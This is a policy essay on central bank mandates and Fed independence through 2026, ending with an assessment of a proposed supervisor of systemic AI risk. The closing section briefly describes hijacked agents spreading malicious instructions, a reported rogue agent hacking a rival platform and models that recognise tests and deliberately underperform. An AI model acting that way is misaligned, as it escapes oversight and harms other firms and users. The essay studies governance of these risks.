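A fixed order of tools, like a ranked mandate, leaves officials less to decide for themselves. Tucker expects such limits to help the public accept decisions by people it cannot vote out. His critics doubt that any mandate is narrow, that narrowness keeps an agency out of distributional choices, or that a narrow mandate is safe. Supporters of narrow mandates often also claim that a central bank that sticks to its task will keep its independence. Events at the Fed since 2025 are a good test of that claim.

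### Is any mandate narrow?

In 2024 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, called for the ECB to have growth and climate goals. The political theorist Jens van 't Klooster and the economic historian Éric Monnet, who both want greener central banks, welcomed the debate in *Mandates are Never Narrow* (2024) but thought that rewording the mandate would change little.

They argue that mandates are vague. "Price stability" does not specify which prices count, how soon inflation must return to target, or how many jobs a central bank may sacrifice on the way. They infer that a bank also makes a choice when it ignores part of its mandate, because declining to use a power does not shrink the mandate. By their count, the ECB mentioned its secondary objective in only 11 speeches between 1998 and 2019. In 2021, it adopted an ambitious reading of that objective with little input from the EU's elected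 bodies and, in their words, "effectively assigned itself a climate mandate". They conclude that legitimacy depends on who takes part in interpreting the mandate, and that political guidance must continue after the law has passed.

Critics are right that even a narrow mandate can be vague. Suppose inflation is 4% and the target is 2%. One committee brings inflation down to 3%, 2% and 2% over the next three years, and another brings it down to 3.5%, 3% and 2.5%. Prices end up about 2% higher under the slower plan, but fewer people lose their jobs. Both committees are pursuing price stability, and the law does not specify which plan to follow.

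But some mandates are much narrower than others. Anyone can see within a year which of those two plans a committee is following, and can ask it to explain why. If the law tells a bank to support "general economic policies", its officials can favour wind farms, steelworks or neither, and no published figure will show whether they chose well. Tucker's case allows a mandate to leave officials some choices, as long as those choices are few and visible.

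Van 't Klooster and Monnet also think a central bank is free to define price stability in a way that favours a fast energy transition. They argue that high interest rates discourage investment in clean energy, which exposes the economy to more climate shocks and therefore to more inflation later. They would let the bank charge a lower rate when it funds sustainable projects, as many European central banks did for export credit until the late 1990s. This is the apprenticeship argument again, except that it would take longer to check the result. Some of those central banks also worked under ministers for most of the period, which weakens the precedent. France's became independent only in 1993.

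Van 't Klooster and Monnet have a better argument against relying on new legal wording. Congress gave the Fed an employment goal in 1977, and a few years later Volcker's high interest rates pushed unemployment to nearly 11%. They take this to mean that central banks can ignore a mandate they dislike. Another explanation is that Congress named two goals without ranking them, so the Fed had to choose when they conflicted. If Congress had ranked the goals, it would have made that choice itself. The episode therefore supports ranked mandates at least as well as it supports continuing guidance.

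Tucker shares van 't Klooster and Monnet's objection to a central bank interpreting its own mandate in private, since he faulted the Fed for choosing its 2% target with too little public debate. The three disagree about how often politicians should be involved. Tucker wants politicians to set the goal and then stay out until they review the whole arrangement, while van 't Klooster and Monnet want them to stay in continuous discussion with the bank.

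### Who should fill in the open words

Their most modest proposal is that the European Parliament should ask the ECB for a detailed assessment of each new programme, comparing its design with the alternatives. This would address much of the German judges' complaint about bond purchases without making anyone weigh the interests of savers against those of workers.

A bigger step would be a regular procedure in which the Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, specify and rank the ECB's secondary objectives. They would issue proposals, and the treaty would remain the only binding text. Van 't Klooster and Monnet compare this procedure to the British remit letters.

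The comparison has a legal weakness. An Act of Parliament gives the Treasury's letters their force, but the treaty article that forbids the ECB to take instructions also commits governments and EU bodies not to seek to influence its decision-makers. A lawyer could argue that a ranked list of objectives is an attempt to do that. The best reply is that choosing among the EU's policies is not monetary policy, so guidance on it leaves the bank's independence over interest rates intact. The ECB could also refuse a proposal that would weaken its control of inflation, as long as it explained why in public.

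Such guidance would help with the choices the ECB is least entitled to make, such as the one between climate policy and defence. It would also introduce some instability, as the letters of three British Chancellors did on climate. Voting on a short list only once in each five-year parliamentary term would limit that. If legislators could not agree on a list, the ECB would know it had no clear secondary goal to pursue and could reasonably leave the matter alone.

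The most ambitious proposal is a European Credit Council. It would collect views from civil society about the ECB's actions, employ its own experts to examine alternatives, and check whether the ECB's policies fit with those of the European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender. It would make no decisions. Van 't Klooster and Monnet argue that politicians have little reason to learn about an institution they have no say over, so the Parliament cannot question the ECB as an equal. They think a similar council could work in the United States.

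An advisory council's expertise would be useful, but its consultation is riskier, because savers' associations and carmakers would send representatives while workers who unknowingly owed their jobs to a rate cut would not. France had a national credit council after 1945, with seats for unions and employers, but it worked alongside a state that directed much of the country's lending. A council that only advises might be largely ignored, and if it gained influence, the best-organised groups would compete to control it.

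Closer coordination with the government has a discouraging American precedent. From 1942 the Fed held the yield on long-term Treasury bonds at no more than 2.5% to help pay for the war. The cap stayed in place after the war until an accord with the Treasury ended it in 1951, shortly after inflation passed 9%. The arrangement made sense in wartime but lasted too long because the Treasury, which benefited from cheap borrowing, had no reason to end it.

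### Tools that redistribute

The philosopher Peter Dietsch accepts Tucker's condition that an independent agency should not make big distributional choices, but argued in the *American Political Science Review* in 2020 that central banks cannot meet it. Asset purchases and interest rates move large sums between savers and borrowers, owners and tenants, old and young, and officials know this when they choose a tool. If they can foresee who will gain and they have alternatives, their choice is distributional whether or not they want that result. On this reasoning, either central banks should lose some of their independence or Tucker's condition is too strict.

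Tucker's defence relies on intention, since he does not believe central bankers set out to help the rich. Intention alone is too weak a defence. A council that builds a road through a poor district because the land is cheap has not set out to harm the poor, but most people would want elected councillors to answer for the decision.

A better reply is that interest rates help some people at others' expense whoever sets them. Ministers would have stronger reasons than officials to care which voters gained before an election, so ending the central bank's independence would keep the redistribution and add a motive to abuse it. The condition makes more sense as a ban on deliberately choosing who gains than on having any distributional effects.

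The size of the effects matters too. Bank of England staff estimated that the Bank's easing after 2008 slightly reduced inequality, and the studies disagree mainly about wealth. Governments can also compensate people who lose. If a rate cut cost a million retired tenants £200 a year each, compensating them would cost £200m a year, less than a tenth of one percent of what Britain spends on pensions and benefits.

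Dietsch's argument still holds in two cases. First, governments rarely pay such compensation, and for some losses they have an electoral reason not to. When house prices rise, people who cannot afford a home lose, but homeowners are pleased, and they vote. Second, in an emergency, officials decide which firms to save. In 2008 the Fed lent to support Bear Stearns and AIG but not Lehman Brothers, and creditors of those firms gained or lost billions as a result. The statistical defence does not apply to a choice between named firms, which is a good reason to require a minister's consent for such loans while leaving routine interest rate decisions as they are.

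### What a narrow goal leaves out

Van 't Klooster and Monnet also cite the 2008 crisis as an argument against narrow mandates. Global banks took on increasing risk, supervisors did not intervene, and a crash followed. In their view, this shows the danger of giving officials too little freedom to rethink their task. They see the general wording of central bank laws as a strength because it lets central banks respond quickly to something new.

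The objection rests on three claims: officials focus on the goal they are judged on, steady inflation can hide a dangerous lending boom, and missing the boom can do far more harm than steady prices do good. All three were true in the years before 2008. American mortgage debt roughly doubled between 2000 and 2007 while inflation stayed fairly low.

Whether a broader mandate would have helped is much less certain, because the Fed already had one. It was responsible for jobs as well as prices, it supervised the large banking groups, and since 1994 it had held the power to ban unfair mortgage lending. It issued no general rules under that power until July 2008, and its officials mostly did not use the authority they had. Adding goals to a mandate does not guarantee that officials will attend to them, as one would expect from Tirole's work on self-fulfilling reputations.

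Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, shows what can happen when rate-setters consider household debt as well as inflation. It raised its interest rate from 0.25% to 2% in 2010 and 2011, partly out of concern about that debt. Inflation fell to about zero, unemployment stayed near 8%, and households went on borrowing. Lars Svensson, a deputy governor who had voted against the increases, left in 2013, and the Riksbank cut its rate to zero the following year. One episode cannot settle the matter, and a defender could say that debt would have grown even faster without the increases. But the Riksbank missed its inflation target, which people could check, while pursuing a goal for household debt that they had no way to check.

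A separate committee with its own tools avoids this trade-off, but the critics have a point that it does not address dangers outside every committee's remit. Britain's Financial Policy Committee can recommend that ministers bring new activities under regulation, and ministers then decide. This takes time, and the gap stays open if legislators ignore the warning, but voters can at least hold them responsible.

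### The claim that staying narrow protects independence

Kevin Warsh told the Senate Banking Committee on 21 April 2026, when he was seeking confirmation as Fed chair, that "Fed independence is largely up to the Fed" (Warsh 2026, *Opening Statement by Kevin Warsh*). He called low inflation the Fed's "plot armor", the device that keeps the hero of a story alive, and said that people may lose faith in the whole arrangement when inflation surges. He also said that the Fed must "stay in its lane", because it puts its independence at greatest risk when it strays into fiscal and social policy, where it has neither authority nor expertise.

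Warsh defended the Fed's independence in monetary policy, but he did not think its officials deserved the same deference over bank supervision, public money or international finance. Nor did he think politicians do much harm by saying what interest rates they would like. Reuters' *Fed chief nominee Warsh commits to central bank’s independence, with limits* (2026) noted that he had used the phrase about lanes before, to criticise the Fed's research on climate change and its "inclusive" employment goal. It added that the Fed had by then largely abandoned its focus on climate.

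The House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee had reached a similar view of the Bank of England in *Making an Independent Bank of England Work Better*, published in November 2023. The committee supported independence but worried that the growing list of secondary matters in the Bank's remit, including climate change, could draw the Bank into government policy and distract it from price and financial stability. It asked the Treasury to cut back the remit. It also thought that scrutiny had not kept up with the Bank's powers, and wanted Parliament to review the Bank's remit and performance every five years.

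The Lords warned of a possible attack and did not claim that one had taken place. A year later Rachel Reeves restored the emphasis on climate that her predecessor had reduced, so the advice to shorten the list in the Chancellor's letter had no lasting effect. The proposed review every five years is better than that advice because it makes legislators responsible for the length of the list, whereas a Chancellor who likes adding items has little reason to remove them.

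Warsh's argument implies that a central bank would face less pressure if it stayed out of climate and social policy, and also if it kept inflation low. Events in 2025 and 2026 provide evidence on both predictions.

### What the president attacked

By the time Warsh testified, the Fed had given up most of the work he disliked. It left the climate network in January 2025 and dropped the word "inclusive" from its strategy on 22 August. Three days later, President Trump told Lisa Cook, a Fed governor appointed by President Biden, that he was removing her. No president had tried to remove a governor since the Fed was founded in 1913.

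The administration and its allies used several kinds of pressure, none of which formally concerned climate or social policy.

| Pressure | Stated ground | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt to remove Cook, from August 2025 | False statements on mortgage applications, which she denies | She is still a governor; a White House committee has set a hearing for 14 December |
| Criminal investigation of Powell, January 2026 | His testimony to senators about a building renovation | A judge quashed the subpoenas; prosecutors closed the case |
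| Public demands for much lower interest rates | The cost of government debt; low inflation | The Fed raised rates in September |

Stated grounds can hide other motives, so the evidence about motive matters more. The Justice Department served the Fed with grand jury subpoenas on 9 January 2026. Two days later, in *Statement by Federal Reserve Chair Jerome H. Powell*, Powell (2026) placed them in the context of the administration's "threats and ongoing pressure". The Bond Buyer reported him as saying that the threat of criminal charges followed from the Fed's refusal to set interest rates according to the president's preferences. Cook has similarly called the mortgage allegation against her a "manufactured pretext" for punishing her votes on interest rates, according to The Korea Herald's *US Supreme Court rejects Trump bid to fire Fed's Cook* (2026).

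Powell and Cook have an obvious interest in that account, but Judge James Boasberg, who had none, reached a similar conclusion in March about the investigation of Powell. He found "essentially zero evidence" of a crime and called the government's justifications pretextual, according to The Bond Buyer. The Star's *Justice Dept drops investigation into Fed Chair Powell, removing obstacle to Warsh* (2026) reports that he found the subpoenas' improper purpose was to press Powell to cut rates quickly or resign. No court has made such a finding about the attempt to remove Cook.

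The president's own demands support the same conclusion. NDTV Profit's *'Now We Should Lower Interest Rates,' Trump Says After Warsh Call* (2026) counts six rate cuts between September 2024 and December 2025, after which Trump still wanted rates of 1% or lower. In July 2026 he called for a cut of three percentage points and claimed that it would save a trillion dollars a year, as quoted in OMFIF's *Jackson Hole 2026* (2026). Investors hold roughly $33 trillion of federal debt, and 3% of that is about a trillion dollars. But the Treasury pays a fixed rate on much of that debt until it matures, so any saving would take years to arrive. The saving would shrink or vanish if investors expected inflation and demanded higher rates on new bonds.

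This is the temptation that the commitment argument describes, except that it comes from government debt rather than unemployment. A government that owes trillions gains from interest rates that are too low, and it would want them even if its central bank had never studied climate change. Warsh's first prediction therefore fails here, since the pressure on the Fed grew after it narrowed its work.

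Wider goals did cause some damage of another kind. In March 2022 Sarah Bloom Raskin, Biden's nominee to oversee bank supervision at the Fed, withdrew after Senator Joe Manchin, a Democrat, refused to support her because of her views on climate and energy. In September 2025 Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, published an essay that named mission creep as a threat to the Fed's independence. Complaints about mission creep gave the Fed's opponents a respectable argument at a time when the president wanted lower interest rates. A central bank that had stayed closer to its mandate might have found more defenders, though nobody can show how many.

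Bessent later called for more use of a Fed facility that lends dollars to foreign central banks against their Treasury bonds, so that they need not sell the bonds, according to a 2026 OMFIF article by Mark Sobel, a former Treasury official. Sobel saw this as a sign of "creeping fiscal dominance", in which the government's need for cheap borrowing begins to dictate the central bank's policy. If the Fed expanded the facility to lower the government's interest bill, that would be mission creep under outside pressure, because the Fed would be using an existing tool for a goal that Congress has never given it.

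### Inflation as armour

The other prediction, that low inflation protects a central bank, fits the evidence somewhat better. US inflation has been above the Fed's target for years. At the Fed's annual conference in August 2026, Warsh, by then its chair, counted 65 months of elevated inflation and placed the responsibility "squarely with the central bank". Pringle (2026) reported in *Kevin Warsh finally threw Wall Street some crumbs on what he’s thinking* that inflation over the previous year was 3.7%.

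Public anger may make an institution easier to attack. But a president who was worried about inflation would have asked for higher interest rates, and Trump asked for lower ones. He had made similar demands when inflation was low. In September 2019 it was under 2%, and he wanted rates at zero or below. He did not remove a governor or launch a criminal investigation during his first term, and low inflation may be part of the reason. Much else also changed between his two terms, though, including his willingness to test the limits of his powers.

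Warsh's time as chair is a harder case for his view that independence is largely up to the Fed. In September 2026 the Fed raised interest rates, as its mandate seemed to require. Trump said he did not blame Warsh but thought he should have voted against the increase (The Straits Times, *Trump says Fed chair Kevin Warsh called him*, 2026). On 7 October Trump set up a committee to investigate Cook again. Krishna Guha, an analyst at the investment bank Evercore ISI, suggested that Trump believes a hostile board is constraining Warsh. Removing Cook would give Trump a vacancy to fill on the seven-member board.

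The Fed's independence depends partly on its own choices. Trump and Warsh have spoken several times since May, and the calls Trump has revealed do not appear in the Fed's published calendars. Powell disclosed his meetings with Trump on several occasions and described what they had discussed. Warsh could do the same without harming monetary policy, and outsiders could then judge whether Trump's views were affecting Warsh's votes.

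### What stopped the attacks

Judges did the most to stop the investigation. After Boasberg quashed the subpoenas, prosecutors said they would appeal, but they dropped the investigation in April, and in May *Pirro will not appeal judge’s quashing of Fed subpoenas* (The Washington Post, 2026) reported that they had also given up the appeal. Thom Tillis, a Republican on the Senate banking committee, helped by saying he would oppose any Fed nominee until the matter was resolved. The investigation delayed the Senate's consideration of Warsh (Fortune, 2026), so the president could not install his chosen chair while his prosecutors were pursuing the sitting one. In September an independent watchdog rejected the allegation of misconduct over the renovation.

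In *Trump v. Cook* the Supreme Court gave Cook a limited victory. According to the Congressional Research Service, the majority rejected the government's claim that courts cannot review a president's reasons for removing a governor. It held that a governor must receive notice and a chance to answer the charges before a removal takes effect, and that judges may keep her in office while she sues. The majority did not decide whether Trump had cause to remove Cook, or fully define "cause". It said cause must meet a "substantial threshold", which depends partly on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties.

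That leaves the president a way to try again, and he is using it. The new committee has three members, all from his administration, including Kevin Hassett, his chief economic adviser. It planned a closed hearing of no more than four hours on 5 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump renews bid to fire Fed’s Cook with fresh White House inquiry* (2026). Cook's lawyers at first welcomed a chance to present the facts. The hearing later moved to 14 December, according to Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026). ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reported that she then declined to appear and called the outcome predetermined. If Trump removes her after the hearing, the courts will probably have to decide what counts as cause.

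The breadth of an agency's mandate did not determine whether its members kept legal protection from dismissal. AP's *Supreme Court says Fed’s Cook can keep her job for now* (2026) lists the Merit Systems Protection Board, which has the very narrow task of hearing appeals from federal employees, among the agencies whose members the president may now dismiss freely under *Trump v. Slaughter*. The Fed kept its protection even though it has several goals and a large staff of bank supervisors.

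Still, the Court's reasoning gives the Fed a reason to be careful, because the Fed's protection rests on its likeness to the early national banks. That likeness would weaken as the Fed moved further from managing money, and Warsh has already conceded that independence does not fully extend to bank supervision. The vote was five to four, and a future majority could accept the Fed's independence over interest rates but reject it over everything else.

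### Wider goals and public trust

Presidents and voters may object to different things, so whether wider goals reduce public trust in a central bank is a separate question. The polls suggest that people react to the economy.

Gallup asks Americans each April how much confidence they have in the Fed chair to do the right thing for the economy. In 2020, 58% had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in Powell. Over the next year the Fed adopted the "inclusive" employment goal and joined the climate network, and in April 2021 the share was still above 50%. By April 2023, after the worst inflation in 40 years and a steep rise in interest rates, it was 36%. The Bank of England's survey shows a similar fall. In August 2023, people dissatisfied with the Bank's control of inflation outnumbered satisfied people by 21 percentage points, the worst balance since the survey began in 1999.

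Trust in the ECB dropped sharply in the euro area after 2008, more than ten years before the bank published a climate plan. Michael Ehrmann, Michel Soudan and Livio Stracca used the Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, to study the fall and attributed it to the worsening economy, a general loss of trust in European institutions, and the troubles of the banks, with which the public associated the ECB.

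These findings support Warsh on inflation but give little support to the idea that climate or social work reduced public trust in central banks. The evidence is seriously limited, however, because none of these surveys asked about wider goals. Most respondents had probably never heard of the climate network, so it could hardly have lowered their trust. When the ECB invited comments for its 2021 strategy review, many of the people who replied wanted it to do more about climate change, but they had chosen to take part and probably cared more about the subject than most.

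An experiment would provide better evidence. Researchers could tell half of their respondents, chosen at random, that the central bank pursues price stability, and the other half that it pursues price stability and supports climate policy, then ask both groups how much they trust it. To have a good chance of detecting a three-point difference, they would need about 4,400 people in each group, several times the size of an ordinary opinion poll. They should also ask whether respondents would accept a decision that hurt them, because that willingness is closer to legitimacy than trust is.

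The average could still mislead. Suppose the climate goal raises trust from 50% to 60% among the half of the country that likes it and lowers trust from 50% to 40% among the half that dislikes it. Average trust would stay at 50%, but the bank's standing would now depend on which half had won the last election, which its independence is meant to prevent. Researchers would need to report results by party. They would also need to repeat the experiment after a change of government, because people may trust a wider mandate only while their own side decides what it covers.

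## Would a supervisor of systemic AI risk pass the tests for independence?

The Supreme Court spared the Fed largely because of its history. A new agency can't have such a history, so the case for its independence has to rest on its task. A supervisor of systemic AI risk would be a public body responsible for preventing failures that spread across many interacting AI agents.

### How a failure spreads from agent to agent

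An AI agent combines a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI system like those behind chatbots, with software that lets the model use tools and respond to the results. Companies already use agents to process documents, answer customers and write code, and some agents now deal with other companies' agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts these arrangements by who is in charge. One organisation may control every agent, several may share a platform and its rules, or agents may meet on the open internet under no common authority. When agents from different organisations interact, a failure can come from the interaction itself, which no single organisation's controls cover.

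Many agents run on the same few models and so make the same mistakes. Suppose three agents check each payment for fraud, and each misses one fraud in 100. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss one fraud in a million. If they share a model and fail on the same payments, all three miss one in 100, and their agreement makes the result look reliable. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls this "monoculture collapse" and notes that a single malicious prompt could trigger every agent at once.

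*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured the effect on agents that answered 50 forecasting questions. If the errors of N forecasters have an average correlation of ρ, together they are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. Agents on the same model had a correlation of 0.68, so ten of them were worth about 1.4. A market of ten such agents was right 67.6% of the time, no better than one agent working alone. Between different model families the correlation was 0.40, which makes ten agents worth 2.2. Adding more agents hardly helps, because the formula never rises above 1/ρ. Even a thousand agents from different families would be worth only about 2.5.

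*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found higher correlations, from 0.74 to 0.82, between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions, though some of the answers may have been in the models' training data. How much of this agreement is a problem is open to dispute, because *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that any measure of excess agreement depends on what one assumes independent models would do. Two models may both get an easy question right simply because both are competent. A supervisor would have to choose the baseline, and firms that disliked the result would attack the choice.

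Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, expect agents trained on overlapping data to settle on similar strategies without colluding, which could lead many investors to sell the same asset in the same minute. They also worry that critical services depend on a handful of cloud and model providers, any of which could fail.

A fault can also pass from one agent to the next. Suppose a hijacked agent sends a malicious instruction to 20 others, and each has a 4% chance of obeying it and passing it on. Each hijacked agent then hijacks 0.8 others on average, and the outbreak typically dies out after about five agents. At 6%, each hijacks 1.2 others, and the outbreak can spread through the whole population. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by two Fed economists writing in their own name, finds a threshold of this kind in a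 mathematical model. Cutting links between agents, or running them on different models, helps keep the average below one. But agents also address each other in ordinary language, so a hijacked agent can spread the fault by persuasion too. If persuasion adds 0.3 to the original 0.8, the average rises to 1.1 and the outbreak can spread, although the technical links are as safe as before.

Reed and colleagues cite a report in The Times of 22 July 2026 that a rogue OpenAI agent had hacked a rival platform by itself. The case is evidence that an agent can act against another firm without permission, but it is much weaker evidence that failures will spread among many firms' agents.

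### What the proposals would build

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), the most detailed of the 2026 proposals, borrows from the bank rules that followed the 2008 crisis. Developers, testers and researchers would report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and signs that a system was escaping control. A government coordinator would pass each report to a working group that already has a response prepared. Riskier systems would have to meet stricter safeguards, such as isolation from networks, independent audits and slower deployment.

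Three scores would determine how strict a developer's requirements are. The first multiplies the computing power used to train a model by its autonomy and its reach, both rated from 0 to 1. A model trained with 100 units of computing power that has autonomy of 0.9 and reach of 0.1 scores 9. If its developer connects it to many more systems and its reach rises to 0.6, it scores 54, though the model itself has not changed. The second score counts hours of expert testing, and the third rates how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. Developers whose failure would endanger everyone would face the toughest requirements, as the largest banks do. Safeguards would tighten across the industry when capabilities advanced quickly and relax when progress slowed.

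Mehta would start with a voluntary pilot covering only the systems that developers use internally. That leaves out agents that deal with other organisations' agents, which are the ones that most worry Reid and colleagues.

*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes stress tests in which financial regulators would feed the same misleading signal to many firms' models and add up the damage, including second-round effects. It also proposes an index of how far markets depend on similar models, and extra capital requirements where models are highly correlated. These ideas follow from a theoretical model, and the paper presents them as conditional on the model's assumptions.

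Nagaraj and Lee doubt that monitoring and buffers would be enough. Bank capital works because money can replace lost money, but no reserve can undo the leak of a million medical records. In their model, two things reduce the system-wide risk of irreversible harm: firms can take the dangerous action out of the agents' reach, or the authorities can limit everyone's dependence on any one foundation model beforehand. This result assumes that review cannot intercept an irreversible action. That is reasonable for a data leak but less so for a large payment, which a bank can hold for an hour while somebody looks at it.

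### Who holds the nearest powers

No country has an AI systemic supervisor. The existing bodies either deal with one model at a time or coordinate policy.

| Body | What it can do | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Enforce duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models | The European Commission, of which it is part |
| UK AI Security Institute | Test models and publish research, with developers' cooperation | A government department |
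| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Evaluate models and develop standards | The Commerce Department |
| US Super Intelligence Force | Coordinate federal policy and write a report | The president and his chief of staff |

The EU's AI Office comes closest to being a supervisor of systemic AI risk. The AI Act requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, test them adversarially and report serious incidents. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission can also demand information and impose fines from August 2026. But each duty falls on one provider for its own model, so nobody is responsible for how several firms' agents behave together. The Office is also far from insulated, because it belongs to a Commission that promotes Europe's AI industry.

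British financial regulators may soon do more to oversee AI within their own sector. Reed and colleagues report that the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended AI stress tests by the end of 2026. They also expected the major AI providers to be designated "critical third parties" by then, which would put them partly under financial regulation.

In the United States, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it will consult AI companies, consumer and religious groups, and providers of critical infrastructure. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* reports that the force's task is to keep America in the lead, and that it must report on risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027. Clayton, the director of national intelligence,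 chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020, and Tucker used his change of emphasis there as an example of an agency choosing among public goals.

The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* says the task force's job is to coordinate investigations and lawsuits. Mehta notes that the Commerce Department's evaluators have no power to require incident reports.

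Several bills would go further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a Department of Artificial Intelligence that could enforce a pause in advanced development, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. A draft by the developer Anthropic would give the Commerce Department a much narrower power. None of these proposals is law, and an executive order rules out mandatory licensing of new models.

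### The goal

None of these proposals applies Tucker's seven conditions to the body it would create or empower. The verdicts below are therefore this report's own, though the evidence comes from published sources.

His first condition is that the legislature can specify the goal. Anthropic's draft shows that legislators could at least write numerical thresholds into an AI law. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only if the danger was foreseeable, imminent and large enough to cause losses above $1 billion or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

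That threshold concerns the release of a single model. For failures among agents, a legislature would need something closer to a resilience standard, for example that hospitals and payment systems must keep working for three days if any one foundation model fails. Such a goal can be written and checked. A duty to "prevent systemic AI risk" would fail the condition, because a supervisor could find a link between AI and almost any harm, just as a stability committee could find one between gambling and financial stability.

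### Settled preferences

Many Americans want the government to act on AI. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) cites a September poll in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast. In a November exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Some of that concern is about electricity and land, since voters also passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres.

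AI industry employees raised the question of speed in a July 2026 letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) notes that by October the heads of the leading developers were also calling for a slowdown and regulation. The president has resisted anything that might hold the industry back and prefers that companies police themselves. At the other extreme, Sanders wants a permanent ban on systems that surpass human abilities.

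Agreement among employees and executives would anyway not meet Tucker's condition, which concerns the public's preferences rather than experts'. Congress is also far from agreeing on a measurable standard that would survive a change of power. The Associated Press reports that lawmakers disagree even about whether federal rules should override state rules. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 House votes and 67 Senate votes if everyone votes, so a lasting standard would need dozens of Republicans.

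Tucker also requires the problem to do major harm to society, as banking crises do. Baker Botts notes that, judging by the incidents the leading laboratories have disclosed, AI has not yet caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Waiting for a catastrophe would be a poor way to meet this condition, but because none has happened, few voters have had to decide how much they would pay for protection.

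AI policy as a whole does not meet the condition. A narrow goal, such as keeping hospitals open when an AI model fails, might meet it, but only after legislators have set a numerical target and left it unchanged.

### Commitment

Anthropic has shown how hard it is to keep a promise of caution. Its first safety policy, in 2023, included commitments to pause if its safeguards fell short. Mehta records that the February 2026 version replaced those commitments with safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

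This resembles the minister's promise of zero inflation. A pause looked like the best plan in advance, but not once it would have let a rival pull ahead. The temptation to abandon it came from competition, and a law that bound every developer equally would remove much of that temptation, whoever enforced the law. Nagaraj and Lee's model also supports regulating security, because each firm ignores the harm its own weakness does to others. If a safeguard costs a firm £10m and saves it £6m, the firm will not buy it, even if it would save other firms £20m. Both examples are reasons to regulate, but they don't show that the regulator should be independent of ministers.

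The case for independence requires evidence that politicians cannot keep to a policy of their own choosing. Mehta's example, the American executive order on AI safety that a later administration revoked, does not show this. A new president who drops a policy he opposed has broken no promise, and elections exist to allow such changes. A better argument is that politicians are always tempted to weaken strict rules, which lower share prices and delay products at once, while the failure they prevent might have happened only under a successor. The Associated Press describes the president as seeing AI as an engine for the American stock market, and any government in a boom would feel the same temptation. Tucker accepts the same problem in financial regulation as a reason for independence.

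So there is a fair case for letting an independent agency enforce a standard that legislators have already chosen, though this has little bearing on who should choose the standard.

### Tools that work

None of the proposals reports a trial of its own tools. Mehta ran no experiments and presents the three scores as measures that a pilot would calibrate or reject. Nagaraj and Lee call all their numbers illustrative and leave estimating real risks as an open problem. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2026), a survey, found that most evidence on how agents perform comes from simulated markets, and that researchers still need to develop stress tests for many agents acting together.

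Governments and developers routinely test single models, but Mehta cites research showing that some models can recognise a test and deliberately underperform. A good result for one model is also weak evidence of how a thousand agents will behave when they react to one another.

A cruder tool might work sooner because it needs no theory of how agents behave. A supervisor could warn banks that it would cut off one widely used model at some point in a given month, do so for a day, and publish which services kept running. But this drill would test only how banks cope with an outage. A bank that switched to a second model would pass, although the correlations between models suggest that the second would often make the same mistakes.

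Tucker's condition also requires a community of experts outside the agency. Plenty of people understand AI, but many of the best informed work for the developers, and outsiders often have to test models with much less access. Under Mehta's provisional weights, an hour of testing by someone who can only send the model questions counts for a fifth as much as an hour with full access to its workings.

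A supervisor might also act too slowly. Credit booms build over years, but Mehta puts the cycle of AI progress at weeks to a few quarters, so a committee that reviewed its requirements twice a year could be late every time. On present evidence, the proposed tools fail this condition. Outage drills have the best chance of meeting it, and a supervisor could cheaply test whether they do by running a few.

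### Distribution and power

Enforcing a resilience requirement would give an agency a very different kind of power from deciding how fast AI may advance. Under the three-day rule, a hospital that used agents would need staff or other software to fall back on. This backup would cost money and might slow the spread of agents a little, but developers could still train whatever they liked. The House bill, by contrast, would halt the training of systems above a set amount of computing power until a new department had written its safety rules. Officials whom voters cannot remove should not control such a pause, because it would influence which firms win, whose jobs change, and how the United States stands against China.

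Mehta's plan to tighten safeguards during a surge of progress falls between the two, because one of its stated purposes is to dampen the race between developers. Tucker would let a financial regulator raise requirements in a boom to keep the system as resilient as before, and the same reasoning could apply here. If new models find software flaws twice as fast, a hospital may need six days of cover instead of three. But an agency that tightened its rules simply because progress was fast would be choosing the speed of progress. The agency could show which it was doing by publishing the loss of resilience that each change was meant to repair.

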